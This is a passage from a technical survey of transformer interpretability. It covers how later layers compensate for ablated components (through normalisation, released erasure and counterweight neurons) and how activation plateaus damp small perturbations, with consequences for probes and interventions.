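In both runs without A, accuracy drops to chance at A's position and has recovered by C, but only the last row contains any self-repair. In the middle row, C and D write the same output as they do when A is present. A's direct and total effects are both 1, so self-repair is zero.

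The accuracy measure that Rezaei Balef and colleagues use has the same weakness. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive row gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so it doesn't change if the gap between the scores shrinks but their order stays the same.

In another of their experiments, they trained a small model with a single layer that runs six times, and it performed almost as well as one with six different layers. This makes redundancy a serious possibility, because when each pass does a similar job, later passes will make up for a missing one just by doing that job again.

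Accuracy curves therefore cannot show whether tabular models repair themselves. A researcher could test this as McGrath and colleagues did with Chinchilla, by measuring how much each later layer contributes to the correct label's logit with and without the skipped layer. If the model repairs itself, those contributions should change in a way that offsets the loss of the skipped layer.

If an auditor ablates a layer of a language model and sees a lens's output return to the right word a few layers later, the later layers may have changed their output in response, or they may have added the same support for that word that they add when no layer is ablated.

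### What a small ablation effect leaves open

Suppose an auditor applies a lens to GPT-2 Small just after the name movers have written "Mary". To check that the model uses what the lens shows, the auditor ablates the three heads, and the margin falls by 5%. In the undamaged model, these heads have the largest direct effect on the answer. The small drop shows only that the model can produce the answer without them, not that they hardly matter when present.

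Ablation can also rank components in the wrong order when later layers compensate for some losses more than others. In Chinchilla 7B, compensation depends on depth. A middle layer that contributes 2 logits may have a total effect of 0.6, while a layer near the end that contributes 1 logit has a total effect of about 1, because almost nothing comes after it. The late layer then looks more important, though it contributes half as much. McGrath and colleagues warn that automated searches ranking components by total effect will therefore give misleading results about the intact model. They also suggest that the model may be especially likely to compensate for the loss of important components.

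Total effect is the right measure for an auditor who wants to disable a behaviour by removing a component, and a small value is a sign that the behaviour will survive. An auditor who wants to know how the model arrived at an answer also needs the component's contribution in the undamaged run and any effect it has through later components.

If a component has a large direct effect but a small total effect, the next step is to find which later components changed their contributions and remove those too. Gong and colleagues did this with the name movers and their backups. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each group alone.

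## What produces self-repair: normalisation, released erasure and standing opposition

The experiments on Chinchilla 7B and on GPT-2's name mover heads used narrow sets of prompts and traced the compensation to later layers and heads. Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads on ordinary text and also found self-repair, but some of it came from the final normalisation step, which only rescales the residual stream.

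### Removing single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of The Pile, its training data. For each head, they recorded the direct effect (DE) on the correct next token, then resample-ablated the head and recorded how much that token's logit changed. Self-repair is the gap between the two effects, which they write as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE,$$

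where $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's own contribution. The substitute output usually adds almost nothing to the correct token, so $\Delta DE$ is close to minus the head's original direct effect.

Because most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, Rushing and Nanda averaged over the 2% of tokens on which each head contributed most. Many heads in the later layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models showed self-repair, but it was partial, so removing a head usually still lowered the logit. They argue that partial repair should rarely hide an important head, since a few heads matter far more than the rest, though it could put a borderline head on the wrong side of a cut-off.

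The amount of repair varies a lot around these averages. In Pythia-410M, two heads that looked repaired on average had almost no repair on some tokens. On others, the repair exceeded the direct effect, so the correct token's logit rose when the head was removed. For a third head, L20H14, the size of its contribution to a token did not clearly predict how much the logit would change without it. Single heads did not behave more regularly than whole layers, although Rushing and Nanda had thought they would, since removing whole layers, as in the Chinchilla study, might be too drastic. A rule such as "late heads are 70% repaired" therefore does not hold.

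### How normalisation offsets a loss

Heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed self-repair, although no later head or MLP receives their output, because the heads and MLP in each Pythia layer run in parallel. Only $\sigma$, the factor by which the final normalisation divides the stream, can change in response.

Let $h$ be the final stream and $u$ the token's unembedding vector, with the normalisation's learned rescaling included. The logit is $u \cdot h/\sigma$. Removing a last-layer head changes the stream by $\Delta h$ and the factor to $\sigma'$. Rushing and Nanda measure direct effects with the original factor, so $\Delta DE = u \cdot \Delta h/\sigma$. The new logit is then

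$$\frac{u \cdot (h + \Delta h)}{\sigma'} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,(\text{logit} + \Delta DE),$$

and subtracting the old logit gives

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta DE.$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.02. Removing the head lowers the logit to 14.5, and dividing by the smaller $\sigma'$ raises it to 14.79. The net change is −0.21, so self-repair is −0.21 − (−0.5) = 0.29 logits, even though no later component has acted. A 2% increase can offset more than half of the head's contribution because it applies to the whole logit, including what other components contributed.

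The same factor multiplies every other token's logit. If a rival token had a logit of 5 that the head did not affect, that logit rises to 5.1. The correct token's lead then falls from 10 to 9.69. With the divisor fixed, it would have fallen to 9.5, so the rescaling recovers only 0.19 of the lost 0.5. Because multiplying all the logits by the same positive number cannot change their order, this kind of repair can restore some of the model's confidence in its top token but cannot return a displaced token to the top.

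The divisor shrinks because removing a head usually shortens the stream. If the head's output is $a$ and the researcher replaces it with zeros, the squared length becomes

$$\lVert h - a\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 - 2\,h\cdot a + \lVert a\rVert^2.$$

If a stream has length 10, a head output has length 1, and $h \cdot a = 2.5$, zeroing the output shortens the stream to $\sqrt{96}$, or about 9.8, and the ratio of old to new length is 1.02. Zeroing shortens the stream even when the output is at right angles to the rest of it, because such an output still adds length. Resample ablation replaces the output with another of similar size, which often restores part of the lost length.

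The measurements fit this. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens on which it contributed most. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They also found zeroing a last-layer head can shorten the stream by about 5%. In the worked example, a 5% reduction would raise the logit from 15 to about 15.26, so removing a helpful head would appear to help the model. Zeroing one last-layer head in Pythia-160M had this effect on some tokens.

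### How much of self-repair is normalisation?

For each head, Rushing and Nanda added up the changes in the direct effects of later heads and MLPs, and attributed the rest of the self-repair to normalisation. This remainder averaged roughly 30% of the head's direct effect across many layers and models.

The figure is only a rough guide. It is a share of the direct effect, though the paper sometimes describes it as a share of self-repair. On many tokens the remainder was several times the direct effect or had the opposite sign, so Rushing and Nanda counted anything above 100% as 100% and anything below zero as zero. They note that a 30% average could therefore mean that normalisation more than replaces the head on about 30% of tokens and does little on the others. They treat the number as evidence that the effect exists and is not trivial.

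Work on models without normalisation supports that reading. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models to use a constant in place of $\sigma$, which made their predictions only slightly worse. They then measured each head's direct effect by subtracting its output from the final stream and recomputing the normalisation. The usual calculation, which holds $\sigma$ fixed, was off by an average of 49% of the true effect's size in the original GPT-2 Small, but had no error in the version without normalisation.

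That 49% counts errors in both directions, so it is not the share of a head's effect that normalisation repairs. But it does show that the amount of "repair" depends on how a head's direct effect is defined. Baroni and colleagues include the change in $\sigma$ in the direct effect, while Rushing and Nanda count it as a response to the head's removal. Under Baroni and colleagues' definition, last-layer heads in Pythia-1B would show no self-repair.

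### Neurons that stop erasing

Rushing and Nanda also traced self-repair to single neurons. They explain it with the erasure case from the first section's constructed example, in which the cancellation disappears along with the output it cancels. They call this anti-erasure, but "released erasure" is more direct because the later component stops removing something rather than adding anything new.

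The clearest case involves L10H11 in Pythia-160M, a head just before the final MLP layer. Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens where that MLP layer repaired most and picked out the neuron that contributed most to the repair. This neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit in the normal run and lowered it less when the head was removed. The MLP layer as a whole usually raised that logit, so the erasure was not visible in the layer's total.

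A few neurons can account for a large part of the repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the top neuron restored at least 10% of an ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases tested. But the neurons responsible differ from prompt to prompt. For head L10H11, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens. About 40% of the final layer's neurons also changed slightly, in directions that mostly cancelled out.

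Picking the neuron whose contribution rose most favours neurons that started low, so some of those picked would start below zero even if ablation only shuffled the neurons' outputs. Comparing them with the neurons whose contributions fell most would show how much of the pattern comes from this selection. In three of the four models tested, the top repairing neurons were typically erasers, but in Llama-7B, the largest model, this held only for the strongest one.

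### Does self-repair show that layers refine a guess?

Rushing and Nanda suggest that another component can also take over the lost work, which does not happen in normalisation or released erasure. They explain this with the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer improves a running estimate of the output. In their version, an early component writes a signal that a task needs doing, such as copying a name. The first head able to do the task does it and writes a signal that it is done. If a researcher removes that head, the first signal is still in the residual stream, and a later head does the task instead.

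Some heads behave as if they read such a "done" signal. Rushing and Nanda took the output of L21H1 in GPT-2 Medium and added one, three or five times that output to the stream that the same head reads. The head's direct effect fell roughly in proportion to the amount added. Other heads wrote more when they received their own output.

They also took the stream that GPT-2's name movers read and inserted it at the later layers that contain the backup heads, and the backups began to copy names. On more general text, the backups sometimes copy names without any intervention. Both results suggest that the two groups of heads respond to the same signal. However, the transplant has the same effect as zeroing every component between the two groups, so it is a somewhat unnatural test.

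Against the hypothesis, Rushing and Nanda report that induction heads and heads that copy from the previous token did not seem to be repaired. Some circuits also depend on a fixed sequence of steps that layers could not easily divide among themselves. However, the observation about induction heads was informal, and Gong and colleagues found a weak correlation between their scores and compensation that held for induction heads too.

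Rezaei Balef and colleagues (2026) still list self-repair as support for iterative inference. It is weak support by itself, because a model that couldn't pass tasks between components would also show self-repair if it had a normalisation step or neurons that erase. Head L21H1 is better evidence, because it does less when its own output is already in the residual stream. Its response was also gradual, so it is unclear whether backup heads switch on or adjust by degrees to what earlier heads write.

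### Treating an ablation as a dose

Deleting a component cannot answer that question, because it only compares the model with and without the component. In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues published an experiment that varies the strength of the earlier signal. They asked four chat models (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters) whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed in only one fact, and kept the pairs for which the model judged both statements correctly.

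They studied neurons and similar small units, each of which writes along one fixed direction with a strength that depends on the text. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried 53 to 57% of the effect on the verdict. Suppose a core neuron has activation $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner. The midpoint is $m = (a + a')/2$ and the contrast is $\Delta = a' - a$. Setting the neuron to any value $v$ gives a dose of

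$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of +1 is the normal activation, −1 is the partner's activation, and 0 is the midpoint, where the neuron's activation is the same for both statements.

Suppose the activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, and that the average over the dataset is 2.

| Core neuron set to | Dose for the true statement | Dose for the false statement |
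|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 (mean ablation) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | −2 | +2 |

Mean ablation removes the distinction between the true and false statements, as intended. On the true statement, zero ablation more than inverts the neuron's signal, so the neuron signals "false" more strongly than it normally does on the false statement. On the false statement, zero ablation doubles the normal signal. A researcher who treated zero as "off" would therefore average over two opposite interventions.

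Mean ablation is neutral only on average. If another pair had activations of 2.1 and 1.9 and the dataset mean were 2.4, the dose for the first statement would be +4, because the contrast in the denominator is so small. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1. The effect of resample ablation depends on the donor text. Within this task, a donor with the same truth value leaves the signal roughly unchanged, and one with the opposite value inverts it. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that some of the token-to-token noise in earlier studies is variation in the dose. That is plausible, but Rushing and Nanda's texts and donors were not matched pairs, so the doses in their experiment can't be calculated.

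### Counterweights and relays

To measure what a later unit contributes at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues set the core to that dose on both statements, replaced the later unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, and recorded how much the lead of the right verdict over the wrong one fell. A positive contribution, $E$, means that the unit supports the right verdict, and a negative one means that it opposes it. For doses between −1 and +1, they describe the result by a straight line:

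$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

The term "own" is what the unit contributes from other sources when the core is neutral, and $\gamma$ is how strongly its contribution follows the core. A unit with a negative $\gamma$ is a counterweight, which contributes less the stronger the core's signal is. A unit with a positive $\gamma$ is a relay, which passes the signal on.

Neuron 8773 in layer 31 of the Mistral model has an own term of about −0.39 logits and a $\gamma$ of about −0.40. It contributes −0.79 logits in the normal run (core at +1), −0.39 at the midpoint (core at 0) and about zero at full inversion. Ablating the core from +1 to 0 would therefore raise the neuron's contribution by 0.40 logits, which looks like compensation even though the neuron still opposes the right verdict.

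The core could reach 81 of the selected units, and 68 of these (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off. The chat models' base models showed the same pattern, so chat training did not create it. The size of $\gamma$ is also partly predictable from the weights, since it tended to be larger when a unit's input weights lined up more closely with what the core writes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The weights did not show whether a unit was a counterweight or a relay.

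Ahmad and colleagues fitted a straight line to the responses at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then ran the experiment at +½ and −½. The line explained 65 to 91% of the variance at these new doses, depending on the model. But the new doses lie between the old ones, and joining neighbouring measurements predicted the new responses better than the fitted line did. The test therefore shows that the response is smooth and close to linear within this range, but not that a line is the correct form. Most responses levelled off beyond full inversion.

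The smoothness of these lines is evidence against a switch that stays off until the core's signal drops below some threshold. But each point is an average over hundreds of pairs, so the lines could still slope gently if individual pairs had sharp thresholds at different doses. Plotting each pair separately would help settle this.

### The same test on GPT-2's name movers

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the circuit where the idea of backup heads originated. They used two of GPT-2 Small's name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, as the core, and paired each sentence with a version that swapped the two names. Seven of the ten later heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, all seven as counterweights.

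L10H7, the copy suppression head, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. L10H7 accounts for about 70% of the seven slopes combined, so most of the response in this test is released suppression. A smaller part comes from heads that the literature calls backups.

L11H10, which also suppresses names, was an exception because its response curved. It gets much of its information about the core through L10H7, which was also changing. When Ahmad and colleagues added L10H7 to the core and controlled it too, L11H10's response became nearly straight. A compensating head can therefore hide how strongly another head is coupled to the core.

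The last two of the ten, L10H1 and L10H6, hardly responded, although both are documented backups. They are the natural candidates for heads that really do switch on. At a dose of 0, the name movers stop indicating which name is right but still write an average of their outputs for the two names, so a head that responds only when they write nothing would not react. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out components that are inactive in the normal run and come on only after an ablation.

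Gong and colleagues' experiment is closer to that situation because they zeroed the name movers. The backups' response grew as they removed one, two and then all three. This looks more like a gradual adjustment than the whole group switching on at once, but three steps averaged over many prompts cannot show whether any single head has a threshold.

### Why 30% and 4.5% do not conflict

Ahmad and colleagues argue that standing couplings explain self-repair. They found that normalisation could have contributed at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons they audited. Rushing and Nanda's figure of roughly 30% measures something different, so the two results need not conflict.

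If $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.02, Rushing and Nanda's measure applies the extra 2% to the whole logit, which gives 0.29 in the earlier example. Ahmad and colleagues follow a single neuron, so their audit applies the 2% only to that neuron's contribution. One of the Gemma neurons in the audit contributes −1.42 on true statements, and 2% of that is about −0.03. When they inverted the core, its contribution rose by 1.89, and the neuron went from opposing the verdict to supporting it. Normalisation cannot explain that rise or the change of sign, since it only multiplies the contribution by a positive number close to 1. But the audit was not designed to measure the boost to all the logits at once that Rushing and Nanda found.

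The interventions also differ. Deleting an output tends to shorten the residual stream, whereas swapping in the partner's activation replaces one output with another and, at high doses, adds a larger one. In the Qwen model, the stream grew on true statements, so the normalisation made every contribution smaller. Ahmad and colleagues state that their audit does not apply to deletion.

For deletion, the best evidence again comes from Gong and colleagues. They zeroed the name movers in GPT-2 Small while holding every normalisation factor at its normal value. The documented backups kept 81% of the growth in their importance. Other heads, which had shown no growth on average, became less important. So normalisation contributed to the backups' response, but most of that response is real, at least in this circuit.

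The evidence for counterweights is too narrow to show that they explain self-repair in general. Apart from the GPT-2 test, it comes from one true/false question, read at one token. Ahmad and colleagues also chose the units because their output weights favour or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" and "illusion". Choosing them before running any interventions guards against picking units that happened to fit, but units that write less readable vocabulary may behave differently. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is therefore weak evidence about the model as a whole. Rushing and Nanda sample a broader range of text but establish less about the mechanism. Deletion plausibly sets off several effects at once, with standing couplings among the larger ones in the cases that have been measured closely.

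### Is "repair" the right word?

Normalisation and erasure can produce self-repair without any part of the model detecting damage and responding to it, although the word "repair" suggests otherwise. A neuron that erases 70% of an earlier signal, for example, follows the same rule with and without the ablation. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models repaired themselves on purpose, but changed their minds after finding the normalisation effect. Ablation may also put a model into states that no input can produce, and some of the apparent repair may be a side effect of that.

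Ahmad and colleagues go further and say that apparent repair is a counterweight operating as usual. This correctly describes how the later component responds to changes in the earlier one, but it can mislead about what the later component contributes to the answer in a normal run. In the constructed example, suppose the early component A writes $2\lambda$ logits, where the dose $\lambda$ is 1 in the normal run and 0 when A is removed. The later component B then writes $-1.4\lambda$ in the erasure case and $1.4 - 1.4\lambda$ in the backup case. Both fit the dose law with a $\gamma$ of −1.4, so both are counterweights. But in the normal run, the eraser removes 1.4 logits and the backup removes none.

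A negative slope therefore shows that a component moves against the core's signal, but the component can still support the right answer. L10H0, for example, is one of the seven counterweights in GPT-2 Small and also one of the three name movers that contribute most to the right name. A component's effect in ordinary use is its contribution at a dose of 1, which is own plus $\gamma$.

"Compensation" is a safer word than "repair" because it describes the arithmetic without implying a purpose. The coupling may still be useful. The core's signal also varies between ordinary prompts, and a counterweight offsets part of that variation even when nothing has been removed. Copy suppression, which makes GPT-2 less overconfident, is an example. If that is their purpose, counterweights regulate normal signals, and researchers see them as repair because deletion is an extreme case of a weak signal.

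Standing opposition also makes it risky to judge a component by the words its output weights promote. Neuron 13669 in layer 31 of the Mistral model looks like a "true" neuron from its output weights, but in the normal run it lowers the lead of the right verdict by about 2 logits, on true and false statements alike. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that trying to steer a model through such a neuron could push the verdict the wrong way. They have not tested this, but an auditor who inferred the neuron's role from its vocabulary would already be wrong about which answer it promotes.

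## How later layers damp small disturbances in activations

Removing a head or a layer changes the residual stream a lot. When researchers make a small change instead, such as turning the stream slightly towards a random direction, later layers often hardly respond. One theory of how models store information predicts this, because a model that represents more properties than it has dimensions has to stop small unwanted signals from building up.

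### Superposition and interference

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as the text being in French. Researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction in the stream, and that an active feature gives the stream a component along that direction. The stream can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. A model can represent more features than that if their directions overlap, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls superposition. The overlap causes interference, in which one active feature makes others look slightly active too.

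In one of their small networks, five features share two dimensions, and their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Suppose only feature 1 is active, with strength 1. Measured along the five directions in order, the activation is 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, so features 2 and 5 seem to be weakly present. The layer can remove these false signals by subtracting 0.31 from each value and then applying a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Feature 1 keeps 0.69, which later weights can scale back up to 1, and the other four become 0.

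This filter fails when too many features are active together. With features 1 and 3 both at strength 1, the measurements are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5. The filter removes both active features and leaves feature 2, which is inactive. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks used superposition only when features were sparse (rarely active), and that it never helps in a network without the ReLU. Extra dimensions also reduce interference, because two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional stream typically overlap by about 0.016.

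Errors can also grow from layer to layer. Suppose a feature is either off (0) or on (1). If each layer tripled the error, an error of 0.01 would reach 0.81 after four layers, and an off feature would look on. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) study such features and prove that one extra layer can shrink a small enough error by a large factor. A network that alternates such error-correcting layers with computing layers can therefore be very deep, and with $d$ neurons per layer it can handle roughly $d^{1.5}$ features at a time. The proof shows that these networks exist, but not that training produces them.

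It also concerns networks in which each layer's output replaces the previous layer's. In a transformer, a later component could erase the interference from the residual stream, or the interference can stay there while the neurons that read the stream respond only above a threshold.

### Activation plateaus

If models correct errors in this way, a small disturbance should barely affect the output. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, tested this on GPT-2 Small. They took an early activation $h$ and rotated it by an angle $\alpha$ towards a random direction, keeping its length fixed:

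$$h(\alpha) = \cos\alpha\; h + \sin\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\, d,$$

where $d$ has length 1 and is at right angles to $h$. The model's output, measured by KL divergence, barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. This flat range is an activation plateau. Artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution did not have one.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, looked for the cause of these plateaus in GPT-2 Large. They took two prompts that differ only in their last token, blended their early activations in small steps, and patched each blend into the model. For some pairs, the output showed a plateau, staying close to that of the first prompt before switching abruptly to that of the second. For other pairs, it changed steadily.

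The plateaus were flatter and the switch sharper when more layers separated the blend from the measurement. When Shinkle and Heimersheim held the MLP outputs constant across all the blends, the plateaus disappeared, while doing the same to the attention outputs had little effect. The plateaus were almost the same in a version of the model without normalisation, so they evidently don't require it, although normalisation does produce some of the self-repair seen after ablation.

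The MLPs were most sensitive to their input at the point where the output switched. Shinkle and Heimersheim connect this to a study of image classifiers, *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries* (Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues, 2023; it appeared in 2026 as *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?*). The study measured how much a small patch of input space grows or shrinks on its way into a hidden layer. Training stretched the space near the boundaries between classes, which makes similar inputs from different classes easier to tell apart. Plateaus in language models may be the less stretched areas between such boundaries. Plateaus seem to be learned, since *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) found that they emerge during training and become more defined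 in larger models.

### Does damping spare the features?

The theory predicts that a model is more sensitive to small changes along feature directions than along other directions. Damping all small changes equally would not help with superposition, because the model still has to respond to its features.

Heimersheim and Mendel found that pushing one real activation towards another changed the output sooner than pushing it towards an artificial one. But Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, noted that such a push also subtracts the original activation, which has a large effect of its own. When they instead used the difference between two unrelated activations, real and artificial ones had nearly the same effect. Heimersheim has since said that he is less confident in the earlier result.

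Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran a stricter test in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (June 2026), comparing directions with mixtures of those same directions. They rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and measured how far the residual stream moved at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short web texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the rotation angle at which this distance passes a set threshold.

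For two directions, let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the plateau-breaking angles of each one alone, and $\alpha$ that of a mixture. The mixing angle $\varphi$ runs from 0° (only the first direction) to 90° (only the second). They fitted the exponent $p$ in

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

When the two directions are equally sensitive and $p = 2$, every mixture of them breaks the plateau at the same angle as the pure directions. If $p$ is above 2, mixtures need a larger push. An equal mixture needs a push $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as large, which is 1.05 times for $p = 2.3$, 1.12 for $p = 3$, and at most 1.41 for any $p$.

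An exponent of 2 is the dividing line because the response then depends on a weighted sum of squares. Such a response has at most as many independent directions as the residual stream has dimensions, so it cannot favour every feature over mixtures of features when there are more features than dimensions. Exponents above 2 do not have this limit.

| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | How the researchers obtained them | Mean $p$ | Median $p$ |
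|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Average difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Learned by a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | Search for directions with a large effect on a later layer | 2.21 | 2.16 |
| Random difference | Average difference between randomly paired texts | 2.05 | 2.02 |
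| Principal components | Directions along which activations vary most | 2.03 | 1.97 |
| Random | Chosen with no reference to the model | 2.03 | 2.02 |

The first three kinds are candidate features, and the others are baselines. The random-difference baseline is the most informative because its directions are built like the contrastive ones, but from paired texts with no concept in common. The general shape of the model's activations therefore doesn't explain the gap. The contrastive result also held in five other models (from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families) and at other layers, with mean exponents between 2.24 and 2.63. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily to 2.

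The MELBO result is weaker evidence because its 95% confidence interval starts at 2.01 and the method searches for peaks in sensitivity. Sensitivity must dip between two separate peaks, whether or not the peaks are features.

The effect is also small. With an exponent of 2.3, an equal mixture needs a push only about 5% larger. The effect may be larger for the model's true features, which the contrastive directions only approximate. In a two-layer toy network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 along the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. But the toy network uses an activation function that strongly suppresses small inputs, so it is a better check on the method than on the size of the effect in language models.

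A high exponent is not enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, a search for the directions with the highest exponents found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

### How later layers treat natural and artificial activations

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) examines the space around an activation rather than particular directions. Its sphere probe rotates an activation through a full circle while keeping its length constant, as in the formula above, and passes every point on the circle through one or more layers. At each point, the probe measures norm growth, which is the length of the output divided by the length of the input, and speed, which is how far the output moves for a small turn. A basin is a stretch of the circle where norm growth or speed is lower than in the surrounding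 stretches.

One study compared activations from real text with artificial ones in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. The most realistic artificial activations came from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. Both kinds lay in a basin of low norm growth, but real activations usually sat on a small peak inside it, while artificial ones tended to shrink.

Real activations also had separate basins. On a circle through two real activations, speed was low near each one and rose to a barrier in between, whereas two artificial activations usually shared one basin. The table shows how well each measure separates real activations from Gaussian ones, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

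| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm growth, best layer tested | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.965 |
| Norm growth, worst layer tested | 0.555 | 0.618 | 0.478 |
| Height of the speed barrier | 0.963 | 0.984 | 0.938 |

How well norm growth separates the two kinds depends heavily on the layer, and the separation is close to chance at the end of Llama and Qwen. The barriers appear only over several layers, since speed profiles through a single layer looked about the same for both. This fits Shinkle and Heimersheim's finding that plateaus sharpen gradually.

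As artificial activations passed through more layers, their norms grew at a rate closer to that of real activations. Finlayson and colleagues take this as a sign that the model moves them into more natural regions. That may well be right, but a normal growth rate does not show that an activation has recovered any particular content. A Gaussian activation has no correct version to recover, so "correction" here can only mean that it becomes more like activations from real text.

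Matching the statistics of real activations more closely does not seem enough to produce a plateau. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from sparse autoencoder directions, using the statistics and geometry of real combinations. These activations behaved more like real ones but still lacked their plateaus.

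The basins also matter for steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to an activation to change the model's behaviour. Finlayson and colleagues used steering to make Llama 3.1 8B switch from English to Chinese. Adding the vector at a fixed strength can leave the activation short of the Chinese basin or push it past, so they used measurements of the basins to choose a strength for each token that would move the activation to the middle. On held-out Wikipedia text, 10.6% of tokens were still not Chinese, compared with 11.2% with the best fixed strength. On other web text, for which they had not tuned the fixed strength, the share fell from 8.2% to 6.6%. Some of the gain may come from a rule that usually skips tokens already in Chinese.

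### Other explanations for plateaus

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus could reflect a general robustness that models learn in training, rather than superposition. The image classifiers suggest how this could happen, because a network that separates classes sharply will respond less to changes within a class. A reader commenting on Heimersheim and Mendel's report similarly objected that their results would follow even in a model without superposition. But general robustness would not explain why contrastive directions have higher exponents than the baselines.

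Alternatively, later layers may return activations to the range that real text produces. Real activations may lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the residual stream, and layers may move activations that leave this surface back onto it. This account fits the difference between real and Gaussian activations well, but it less clearly predicts the exponents. The directions for wealth and gender gave an exponent of 2.40 as a pair, so the model was less sensitive to a mixture of the two than to either alone. Yet text about a poor woman is as ordinary as text about a poor person, so there is little reason to expect a mechanism that only removes unnatural activations to damp the mixture more. A curved surface could still produce this result, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim consider the account broadly consistent with their data.

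### What damping does to probes and interventions

All of these explanations have the same consequence for someone reading a middle layer, which is that a signal can be visible there and too weak to affect what follows. As a constructed example, let $x$ be the stream's component along one feature's direction, and suppose that a later layer computes

$$\text{ReLU}(2x - 0.5) - \text{ReLU}(2x - 1.5).$$

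This is 0 when $x$ is below 0.25 and 1 when $x$ is above 0.75, with a straight slope in between.

| Case | $x$ | Later layer's output |
|---|---|---|
| Feature absent | 0 | 0 |
| Feature absent, interference from another feature | 0.2 | 0 |
| Feature present | 1 | 1 |
| Feature present, auditor subtracts 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Feature present, auditor subtracts 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

Suppose that the interference of 0.2 occurs on all texts about chess and no others. Among texts where the feature is absent, a linear probe that reads $x$ with a cut-off of 0.1 can then identify those about chess perfectly, although the later layer treats them all alike. Hänni and colleagues prove more generally that, in a wide enough layer with random weights, a linear readout can recover whether any two input features are active together, even though the network was not trained to use that combination. In a real model,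 another component with a lower threshold might still use the 0.2, so damping at one layer does not prove that the signal has no effect on the rest of the model.

When the feature is present, an auditor can make the opposite mistake. Subtracting 0.2 changes nothing, so the auditor may conclude that the model doesn't use the feature, but subtracting 0.8 switches the output from 1 to 0. A test of whether the model uses a feature therefore has to try several strengths, not just a very large one, which can push the activation past the intended basin or out of the range that real text produces.

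Plateaus can also distort the results of the Jacobian lens, which relies on the effect of very small changes. In the example, the slope is 0 at every value in the table, so a lens built from those cases would assign the feature no effect. A regression on the same cases would give a positive slope, because the output is higher when $x$ is higher. Real plateaus are probably not this flat, since the Jacobian lens finds many intermediate words. But the lens may understate the effect of features that are nearly always either clearly on or clearly off.

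## Testing whether the model uses what a readout shows

Decodability means that a readout can recover information from an activation. Reliance means that the model's output depends on that information. A readout can show information that the model doesn't use and miss information that it does.

### Four combinations

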